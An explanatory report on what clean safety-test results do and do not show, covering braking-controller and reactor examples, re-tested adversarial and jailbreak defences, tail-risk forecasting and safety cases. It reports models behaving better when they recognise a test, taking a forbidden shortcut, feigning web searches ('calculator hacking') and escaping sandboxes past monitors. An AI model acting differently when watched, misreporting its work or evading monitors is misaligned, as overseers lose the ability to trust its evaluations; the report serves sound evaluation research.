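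Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, report a case that makes the comparison with random testing easy. It is an ordinary simulated navigation problem with no learned component, in which a moving object must stay out of a forbidden region. About 0.003% of random runs violate the specification. (Their table says that it used 2,000 simulated runs to calculate such percentages, but a single violation in 2,000 would already be 0.05%, so this figure must rest on many more.)

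At that rate, a random tester needs about 33,000 runs on average to see the first violation. A 95% chance of seeing one takes $2.996/0.00003$, or about 100,000 runs, which is about 28 hours at one simulation a second. A tester who does only 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of missing the violation, so someone who began with even odds that the flaw exists should still give it a 43% probability after 10,000 clean runs.

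Kundu and colleagues gave each of their own searches ten attempts, with a limit of one hour per attempt:

- One fits a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no splits on the inputs, to simulated runs and then runs more simulations in the region where the tree predicts trouble. It found a violation in all ten attempts, in about two and a half minutes on average.
- Another trains a neural network to imitate the system and then looks for violating inputs to the network. It succeeded in five attempts.
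- The last gives the same imitation network to a verification program. It ran out of time and found nothing.

On this system, a null result from one attempt of the middle search would have halved the odds of a flaw, while a null result from the verification program would have left them about the same.

The decision-tree search ran out of time on a problem with a line of cars chasing one another, which another tool falsified in all ten runs. But it found a violation in a fuel-control problem where every other tool in the comparison failed. A null result therefore depends on both the search method and the kind of system, and a detection rate measured elsewhere may not carry over.

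Sheshadri and colleagues compared an investigator limited to ordinary chat with one that also had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool. The chat-only investigator identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. With the transcripts, the investigator identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Each did better on a different behaviour, which is a reason to spend a budget on different searchers instead of repeating one.

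If runs were independent, two chat-only runs would both miss the deference 54% of the time ($(47/64)^2$) and the animal-welfare behaviour 0.4% of the time. One run of each kind would miss them 26% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. The mixture halves the chance of missing the deference, where the chat-only search was weak, and slightly raises the chance of missing the animal-welfare behaviour, where it was already strong. Liu and Yang's results suggest that repeated runs of one search are often far from independent, which would strengthen the case for the mixture.

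### Null results that later searches overturned

The best-known cases come from research on image classifiers. Adversarial examples are images with small deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. Many researchers proposed defences against them and tested each one with existing attacks, which mostly failed. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences from one conference. As *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts, seven of them had only hidden the signal that attack algorithms follow, and they broke when the attack took this into account. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen more defences, with the same outcome.

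The original attacks had a $q_1$ near zero against those defences, since they would have failed whether or not the defences were sound. Their failure was therefore very weak evidence. The total of 20 out of 22 is not an estimate of how often published null results are wrong, because these defences were not a random sample.

Re-evaluations of newer systems keep finding the same thing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested defences for language models, warns of defences that appear robust but "in reality offer only a false sense of security". It also reports that human attackers are, for now, often more successful than automated ones, so a null result from an automated search alone should usually be treated as weaker evidence than one from a comparable effort by skilled people. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages as images,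 and two of the defences lost most of their measured robustness when the attack took the defence into account.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tested several defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, using a search designed for each defence. It describes its findings as "what that test yields, not a correction of the original papers". This seems right, and it is fairer to the original researchers than calling their results "overturned". The earlier reports that particular attacks had failed are still true. The new results refute the further claim that no attack would work, which the earlier experiments could not have established.

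*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes that an attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while people expect a defence to hold across many models, datasets and attackers. But one successful attack is little evidence of whether violations are rare, and a defence that a specialist can break after studying it may still stop nearly everyone else.

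A stronger search does not catch every misleading null result. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much a guardrail, a filter that screens what goes into or comes out of a language model, adds to the model's own refusals. With the same attack, prompts, guardrail and judge, the benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none of them, depending only on which text the guardrail was given. Strengthening the attack would not have revealed this problem.

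## When does a clean test record hold for real use?

Even a search with a well-measured detection rate tests the system only under the testers' conditions. Drivers and other users take it onto different roads or ask it different questions, often after the developers have changed it. Applying a clean test record to real use therefore requires a further argument, part of which is arithmetic.

### A correct bound and a 20% failure rate

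Suppose the braking controller collides whenever, and only when, a low sun is straight ahead. The simulator includes such a sun in one of every 100,000 drives, so the probability of no collision in 10,000 random drives is $0.99999^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%. The engineers report an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, which is correct for their simulator. But in a town where a fifth of all drives head east into the low morning sun, the failure rate is 20%.

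Kaur gives the general case, in which all the violations can lie in a region that the tests almost never reach but that makes up almost all of real use. Without an assumption that links the test distribution to the one in real use, a clean test record puts no upper limit on the real failure rate.

The simplest way to link the tests to real use is with a number $S$ such that no type of input occurs more than $S$ times as often in use as in the tests. Violating inputs are then at most $S$ times as common in use, so the bound becomes $3S/n$. With $S = 5$, the bound from the 10,000 clean drives is 15 in 10,000. In the sunny town, $S$ is 20,000 and the bound is 6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

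### Bounds for a changed operational profile

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, refine this for the computer systems that shut down nuclear reactors. They sort the demands on such a system into classes, one for each kind of plant incident. Class $i$ has $n_i$ clean tests, a share $p_i$ of real demands and an unknown failure rate $q_i$. The probability of a clean record is

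$$\prod_i (1-q_i)^{n_i} \le e^{-\sum_i n_i q_i},$$

so at 95% confidence the testers can rule out any set of failure rates for which $\sum_i n_i q_i$ exceeds $\ln 20$, or 2.996. The overall failure rate is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. To find the worst case, treat 2.996 as a budget. Raising $q_i$ uses up the budget at a rate of $n_i$ and raises the overall failure rate by $p_i$, so the worst case spends everything on the class where $p_i/n_i$ is largest:

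$$\text{bound} = 2.996 \times \max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}.$$

If every class is as common in use as in the tests, $p_i/n_i$ is always $1/n$ and the rule of three applies again. In their example, 3,000 tests find no failures, but one rare class then turns out to be 10 percentage points more common than expected, and the most common class is less common by the same amount.

| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share in use | $2.996 \times p_i/n_i$ |
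|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.0509 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0008 |

The bound rises from 0.001 to 0.051. The approximation is loose for a class with only six tests, and the exact figure is $0.102 \times (1 - 0.05^{1/6})$, or 0.040, which is still a fortyfold loss. An older formula by Ehrenberger, which sums over the classes instead of taking the worst one, gives about 0.006 and would mislead anyone who relied on it. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.002, apparently because they left out the factor of 2.996.)

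A small number of extra tests in the rare classes can limit how much the bound rises when use shifts. With 300 more clean tests in class 3, a tenth of the original total, class 1 becomes the most sensitive to a 10-point rise in its share of use, and the bound after such a rise is $2.996 \times 0.178/234$, or 0.0023. With 300 more in every class, the bound stays at the original 0.001 after a 10-point rise in any one class. Testers who know only that no class exceeds 10% of use need $2.996 \times 0.1/0.001$, or 300, clean tests in each class to get the same bound. That is 3,000 tests for ten classes, the fewest this limit allows, and 15,000 for fifty.

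All of this assumes that a class fails at the same rate in use as in testing. That assumption fails in the sunny town if the engineers treat "daytime drives" as one class, because the class's failure rate depends on how many of the drives face the sun. A class that nobody listed has no tests, so the bound can't be lower than that class's share of use. Engineers can plausibly list the incidents that require a reactor shutdown, but nobody has a comparable list of what people will type to a language model.

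### How far safety benchmarks are from real questions

Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words in the prompts and with a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average similarity was 0.18 or 0.19 among prompts within the benchmarks, depending on the method, and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both does not bring the tests much closer to ordinary use.

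These figures can't serve as $S$, because a similarity score averages over all prompts, while $S$ depends on the single most under-tested type. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that however small two standard measures of the distance between distributions (Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance) are, the worst cases under the two distributions can differ by any amount once enough inputs have arrived. So a small distance gives little reassurance about rare failures, though a large one is still a warning.

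Real traffic is also a poor guide to what attackers will do. An attacker reuses whatever prompt worked last time, so a type of prompt that makes up a billionth of ordinary traffic can make up all of one attacker's. In effect, the attacker chooses $S$. Benchmarks like AdvBench may be closer to real attacks than to ordinary questions, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle whether they are, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

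### Ten thousand tests and a billion uses

Even if the test distribution matches real use exactly, a bound of 3 in 10,000 on the violation rate allows about 300,000 violations in a billion uses ($0.0002995 \times 10^9 = 299{,}500$). The same clean test record is consistent with a system that never fails. Lowering the bound to one violation in a billion uses would take about 3 billion clean tests.

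A language model can also fail on only a small fraction of its answers to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions that the models were trained to refuse, without using jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

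Sampling 10,000 answers per question takes a lot of compute, and importance sampling can reduce the number needed. The samples come from the same model with a vector added to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely, and they are then reweighted to estimate the original model's probability of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It needs access to the weights, and the estimate for one wording doesn't carry over to another. For one demeaning question, the model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of a harmful answer of 5 in a trillion. The worst of 25 innocent rewordings with much the same meaning raised it to 1.5 in 1,000.

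### Forecasting beyond the tested range

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures that the tests were too few to show. Their method needs the probability $p$ that each test query draws the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if every sampled answer was harmless. They then do the following:

1. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
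2. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a line here for many distributions.
3. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment and read off the score of the worst one.

Suppose that $p$ is the probability that a query draws a harmful answer, and that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has a $p$ of at least 1 in a million and the worst has a $p$ of 1 in 10,000. The values of $-\ln p$ are 13.8 and 9.2, so going from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000 divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5. If each further tenfold increase in queries does the same, the worst of 10,000 queries has $-\ln p = 6.14$, or a probability of 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 has 4.09, or 1.7%. So even if the test produced no harmful answers, we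 would forecast that 100,000 queries will include one that draws a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

In its main test, one study measured the probability that four Claude models would produce a particular harmful sentence when asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated questions for each substance. From at most 1,000 questions, it forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the probabilities.

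The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, because $(1.7 - 0.72)/0.28 = 3.5$. Most of these misses must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues tried it over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses is an increase of five orders of magnitude. They expect the trend to continue that far, but nobody has the data to check.

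Schwarzer and Niekum later tried the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one of the worse cases, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times as large.

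They trace the error to three sources. One is noise from having few top scores, which tends to make the forecast too high. Another is that the true tail may bend away from the line in either direction. The last is a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, which always makes the forecast too low. If 1 prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with something it should refuse, a million tests have a 99% chance of missing it, while 10 billion uses will include about a hundred such prompts. Extrapolation can't find these prompts unless the scores on common prompts carry information about them.

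Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real risk, so they recommend checking the result with measurements that weren't used in training.

Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of the worst case. They split 7,725 reworded questions at random and used 30% to predict the other 70%. This was a much easier test because the second set was only 2.3 times as large and contained rewordings of the same questions.

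### The gap between simulator and world

For the braking controller, a simulator is a further source of error, and it enters the bound as a separate term. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a drive ends in a collision on the road but not when someone replays it in the simulator. Then

$$P(\text{real collision}) \le P(\text{simulated collision}) + \delta.$$

If the town's drives differ from the simulated ones by a factor of at most 5 and $\delta$ is 0.1%, the bound is $5 \times 0.03\% + 0.1\%$, or 0.25%. A million more simulated drives would lower only the first term.

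The engineers could bound $\delta$ by driving 500 random scenarios on a test track and replaying each in the simulator. If none ends in a real collision, the rule of three puts $\delta$ below 0.6%. But the track drives alone put the real collision rate below 0.6%, so the simulator doesn't improve that bound if the engineers only count collisions.

To do better, the engineers must assume something about the size of the gap. Suppose all 10,000 simulated drives end with at least 1.5 metres to spare, and real stopping distances differ from simulated ones by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A real collision would then need an error of at least five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so the bound stays near 3 in 10,000. The 500 pairs can show that the typical error is about 0.3 metres, but not how often an error five times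 as large occurs. Glare that the simulator doesn't draw might make the network miss the car, and errors like that do not follow a bell curve. The gap can be large, as it was for Curcio and colleagues' quadrotor controllers, which passed in one simulator and failed in a more detailed one.

Researchers have measured this more directly for language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the results. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

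When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. One of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses was that the simulation would beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same, but it did not.

The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference came from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect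 the largest would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect a mismatch in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

A simulation drawn from real traffic is still a sample, so it can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. If the conversations are sampled independently, the simulation would miss such a failure about 90% of the time.

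### Models that recognise a test

The braking controller gives the same output for the same image wherever the image comes from, but a language model may pick up signs that it is in a test and respond differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested, and during one exercise told the testers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the share of cases in which this model wrote that it was in a test rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of its training, on one set of scenarios resembling its training material. In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, a 2025 study described by The Decoder, Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and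 asked which were which. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the firm Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2:

| Measure | In conventional tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, asked directly, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
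| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how the overseers will judge it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The separate copy's reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

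A model's ability to recognise a test matters for a bound only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without that statement and 53% with it. The test covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

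If this difference holds up, ten runs with the added line would all be clean with probability $0.93^{10}$, or 48%, compared with $0.66^{10}$, or 1.6%, without the line, as in ordinary use. Treating ten clean runs with the line as if they came from ordinary use would therefore overstate the evidence about thirtyfold.

Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites, of whether six models respect warnings while they write code. The models scored 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in comparable real sessions. Their reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, against 4.6–23.5% in real use. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8%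 when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real sessions only roughly, so some of the difference may not be due to awareness of being tested.

Models also vary widely in how much their behaviour changes. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. When the prompt suggested that someone might monitor the answers, the share of choices that followed the rule rose by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

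The newest system cards report how often a model is aware of being tested better than they report how that awareness affects its behavior. cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) quotes the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators read the model's internal states and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. As cheema points out, the card gives hardly any estimate of how much, or in what direction, awareness changed the model's behavior, so readers can't correct the audit's other results for it.

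A cautious reader might discard the 43% of transcripts in which the model recognised the scenario as a test. If an audit had 1,000 clean transcripts, 570 would remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.53%. Even that bound is too optimistic, because the remaining transcripts aren't a random sample and include few of the kinds of scenario the model tends to recognise.

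### Why more tests of the same kind do not help

Suppose an unsafe model decides once whether it is in an evaluation and, if it thinks so, behaves well throughout. Let $a$ be the probability that it recognises the evaluation and $p$ its failure rate otherwise. The probability of $n$ clean tests is

$$a + (1-a)(1-p)^n.$$

The likelihood ratio of the unsafe model to a safe one never falls below $a$. If $a = 0.9$, someone who starts at even odds will always put the probability that the system is unsafe above $0.9/1.9$, or 47%, no matter how many clean tests they see. Salako and Zhao's system, which gives the same result on every test, has the same effect.

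Other kinds of evidence don't lower the limit if their results depend on the same decision by the model. Adding a red-team campaign and an audit to the benchmark leaves the ratio at 0.9 if the model recognises all three together. Kaur derives this from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If the model's safety affects the results only through a policy that the model adopts when it infers a test, all the results together carry no more information about its safety than that policy does. Kaur presents this as a reason to expect the limit, not as proof that real models behave this way.

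If detection is independent from test to test, more tests do help, but much less than they would if the model detected none of them. Take the 98.9% detection rate from the table and assume that the model behaves well whenever it detects a test. About 110 of 10,000 clean tests then go undetected, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/110, or 2.7%, instead of 0.03%. At a detection rate of 100%, the tests give no bound.

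Real models probably lie between the two cases. All the questions in a benchmark share a format, so a model that recognises one will tend to recognise the rest. Hsu and Arnesen's results also suggest that awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Estimating the effect of awareness takes a different kind of test, such as running the same tasks with and without the cue, or using recorded conversations that the model can't easily tell from real ones.

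### What happens to the record when the system changes

After retraining, the old test record is still evidence about the old weights, but some of the studies above show that the new weights can behave very differently. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained the password model without a safeguard against added risk, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Retraining can also change what a test measures. Fable 5.1 behaved nearly the same with and without the added line about a benchmark, so a tester could reasonably have ignored the label for that version, but ignoring it for the next version would have been a serious mistake.

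A new tool creates a class of inputs that the old tests didn't cover. Suppose a chatbot with 10,000 clean test conversations gains the ability to send email, and 5% of conversations use it. The old tests put no limit on the failure rate in those conversations, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.03% to just over 5%. Another 500 clean tests, all of email conversations, bring it back to 0.03% by Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, because $0.05/500$ equals $1/10{,}000$. This assumes that the tool leaves all other conversations unchanged, which is doubtful if the developers describe the tool in the instructions that the model receives in every conversation.

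A new system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, changes the input in every conversation, so strictly speaking the old tests cover none of the new conversations. The old record applies only to the extent that someone can show the new prompt makes little difference. Jones and colleagues treat system prompts as a source of risk in their own right. They generated 100,000 of them because an instruction to act as, say, a health assistant might make a Claude model more likely to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. Using at most 1,000 of these prompts, they forecast the highest probability of such an answer across as many as 90,000. Given how much rewording alone changed Phi-4's probabilities, a tester has little reason to assume that a rewritten system prompt won't make rare failures more likely.

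Even an unchanged model's test record goes out of date as its users change. In the typical category that Williams and colleagues tracked, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although system prompt updates during the deployments may explain part of this. If only the traffic has changed, testers may not need to start again. They can recompute the bound, $2.996 \times \max_i(p_i/n_i)$, using each class's share of last month's traffic as $p_i$, and then add tests to the class that now sets it.

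## How should a null result be reported in a safety argument?

A regulator or company board deciding whether a system may go into use rarely reads the whole test log. It usually reads a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The safety case cites the log along with other evidence. The sentence that reports the null result matters a great deal, because most readers will learn nothing else about the search.

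### Where a null result enters the argument

A safety case argues for a top-level claim, such as "on dry motorways in daylight, the braking controller causes fewer than 1 collision in 1,000 drives". The engineers break this into smaller claims that they can support separately. They might argue that they have listed the ways the car could hit something, that the controller rarely fails in simulated versions of those situations, that the simulator resembles the road, and that nobody has changed the controller since the tests. They must give evidence for each smaller claim and explain why the evidence supports it.

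The 10,000 clean drives are evidence only for the claim about simulated failures. If the engineers cite them as direct support for the top claim, they skip the other three claims.

Engineers first have to define the scope of the safety argument. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes two decisions this involves. The system boundary separates the parts the designer is responsible for from their environment, and the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the claim should hold. Long adds that safety engineers usually consider harm from intended use, not from adversarial use. But a red team's null result is about people trying to misuse the model, so a language model's safety case needs a separate claim about attackers, which evidence about ordinary users can't support.

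*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk. Long is unsure whether safety engineering methods work for such systems at all, because applying them raises unsolved scientific problems almost immediately.

### The nuclear precedent

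British nuclear regulation shows how a null result can fit into a larger argument. The Office for Nuclear Regulation requires a safety case for safety systems in nuclear plants that demonstrates "production excellence" and adds "independent confidence building measures". Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, explain that production excellence includes meeting the international standards for nuclear hardware and software. The independent measures, such as statistical testing, come afterwards and apply to the finished system.

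At the Sizewell B power station, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the computers that shut down the reactor. They wanted to support a claim, at 99% confidence, of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands. If none of the 5,000 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is $4.605/5{,}000$, or 1 in 1,086, which is slightly better than the claim. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 0.7% chance of passing all 5,000 ($0.999^{5000}$).

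The bound depends on five assumptions in IEC 61508, and Bishop and Povyakalo explain how a reactor's protection system meets each one:

| Assumption | How the reactor tests meet it |
|---|---|
| Test demands follow the operational distribution | Engineers list the events that could require a shutdown, such as a pump failure, with their frequencies and their effects on the plant |
| Tests are independent | The system resets after each shutdown, so the software always starts from the same state |
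| Testers detect every failure | Each simulated event should shut the reactor down, so a failure is easy to recognise |
| There are more than 100 tests | The target requires thousands |
| No test fails | After a failure, engineers correct the software and test it again from scratch |

Tests of a chatbot can easily meet the size requirement and, with some care, the independence requirement. But nobody can list what its users ask and how often they ask it, and judging whether a reply is harmful is much harder than checking whether a reactor shut down.

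The Sizewell B testers could test only one component, not the whole system. Bishop and Povyakalo work out what failure-free tests of components show about the whole system. Suppose a shutdown fails only if two separately designed channels both fail, and each channel passes 2,500 tests. In the worst case, the channels share a fault that all 5,000 tests missed, so the 99% upper bound on the probability of failure is $4.605/5{,}000$. Multiplying the channels' separate bounds, as if they failed independently, would give 3.4 in a million, about 270 times lower. AI developers may be tempted to multiply in the same way when they describe several layers of safeguards. If a model escapes its sandbox in 1 run in 100 and a monitor misses 1 escape in 100 on average, the escapes the monitor misses may still be the ones that matter.

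The Sizewell test supports a modest claim about a system whose developers also had to show production excellence, meaning that they built it well. A learned system has no close equivalent of production excellence, because existing software standards mainly concern how people design, write and check programs. Testing therefore has to support more of the argument, even though the assumptions behind it are less well supported.

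### A ladder of claims

A report can attach four increasingly strong claims to a null result, and each needs everything below it plus something new.

| Claim | What it adds to the premises | For the braking controller |
|---|---|---|
| This procedure found no violation | A complete log and a judge that recognises violations | No recorded collision in 10,000 drives |
| The failure rate is bounded on the test distribution | A stated distribution, independent draws, and a number of tests fixed in advance or a valid stopping rule | Below 0.03% at 95% confidence |
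| The failure rate is bounded in use | Limits on how far use differs from the tests and on the simulator's errors, an unchanged system, and the same behaviour in and out of tests | Below 0.25%, if no type of drive is over five times as common in use and the simulator misses at most 1 collision per 1,000 drives |
| No violation exists | A test of every input, or a proof that covers them all | Not supported |

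The bound in use is about eight times the bound in the simulator. A report that moves from "we found none" to "the system is safe in use" but still cites the 0.03% bound has left out the premises that connect the two claims.

A null result from an adaptive search supports the weakest claim. If the searchers have measured how often they find planted flaws, it also gives a likelihood ratio for whether the system has a flaw of that kind. Neither is a failure rate, so engineers can't use them to bound how often the system will fail in use, however clever the search was.

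Kaur offers a different ladder, in which the number of prompts tested determines which claims a report can make. If no answer is harmful, any number of prompts permits an upper bound on the harm rate. Stronger claims need more prompts. If the unsafe model does harm once in 100 prompts, it takes 138 clean prompts to claim a twofold shift in the odds, 299 to claim a chance below 5% of clearing a model with that harm rate, 458 to claim a tenfold shift in the odds and 915 to claim a hundredfold shift.

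The table is useful for planning but easy to misuse, because its columns are harm rates, which the tester doesn't know. Kaur writes about "a category with a one percent base rate", as if the rate were known. It is safer to read each column as a rate someone has decided to rule out, because a clean test can't show which column the model belongs in.

The order of the rows also depends on the comparison model. The same 299 clean prompts shift the odds by a factor of 20 if the comparison model does no harm, 4.5 if it does half as much harm, and 1.35 if it does 90% as much. So "a tenfold update towards safety" means little unless the report specifies the comparison model. Every row covers only the test distribution, so a developer who reaches the top of Kaur's ladder is still on the second step of the ladder described above.

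### What the report has to state

A reader who wants to check the claim needs answers to about eleven questions.

The report should first give the specification, in the exact words the judge applied, and then the judge's error rate. Testers can measure the error rate by giving the judge cases that people have already labelled. If the judge catches all of 200 staged collisions, its detection rate is at least $0.05^{1/200}$, or 98.5%, at 95% confidence.

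The report should then state the trial unit (a drive, a prompt, a reply, a conversation or a campaign) and give the number of independent trials and the number of violations, both counted in that unit. It should also include near misses if the testers can measure how close a trial came to a violation. If some trials share a template or a road, the report should give the size of the clusters and the correlation within them, or an upper limit on that correlation.

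The report should state the bound's confidence level and whether it is one-sided or two-sided. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57% one-sided and 0.71% two-sided, so two laboratories could report different bounds from identical results.

For an adaptive search, the report should describe the procedure, the budget in queries or working hours, the searchers' access, and the number of separate campaigns. It should also give the positive-control result as the fraction of planted flaws found (such as 18 of 20), the kinds of flaws planted, and the number of false alarms.

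Readers can learn from the stopping rule whether the testers chose the number of trials in advance, whether they discarded any, and how many earlier versions failed. Kaur wants developers to publish the harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy, which would let readers check this information.

The report should list every change to the system since testing (weights, system prompt, tools, filters). It should also either give the argument that connects the test distribution to real use or state that it makes no claim about real use.

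Kaur has published a 22-row reporting template that covers much of this. Kaur also asks developers to report robustness to rewording and attack success on kinds of attack they held back. In the last row, which is the most original, developers declare whether a kind of harm may be too rare for any affordable benchmark to detect and, if so, name the other evidence they are relying on.

The template has no row for the stopping rule, the judge's error rate or changes since testing. Its row for effective sample size also defines $m$ as the number of replies per prompt, but in Kaur's formula for clustering $m$ is the average cluster size. Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts in 52 families of ten similar requests, and testers sample one reply to each. With $m = 1$, the template gives an effective size of 520. With $m = 10$ and a correlation of 0.1 within families, the formula gives $520/1.9$, or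 about 274, so a developer who filled in every row honestly could still overstate the effective sample size by a factor of nearly two.

### Four prompts out of 328

The Claude 2 model card that Kaur cites shows why the trial unit matters. Five replies were sampled for each of 328 prompts, and four prompts were flagged, a rate of 1.2% per prompt. The card doesn't give the rate per reply, but if a prompt was flagged whenever at least one of its replies was, that rate is between 0.24% and 1.2%.

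If each flagged prompt drew between one and five harmful replies, the total was between 4 and 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2% of replies. On one of these prompts, the model went wrong about half the time. Counting that as two or three replies out of five narrows the range only slightly, to between 5 and 18 replies, or 0.30% to 1.1%. Readers could have calculated the exact rate if the card had included the total number of harmful replies.

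The rate per reply applies to someone who asks once, while the rate per prompt applies more closely to someone who presses "regenerate" until the model complies. With fifty attempts instead of five, that person would probably succeed more often than the rate per prompt suggests. A developer who wants to reassure the public about ordinary use and about persistent attackers needs both rates.

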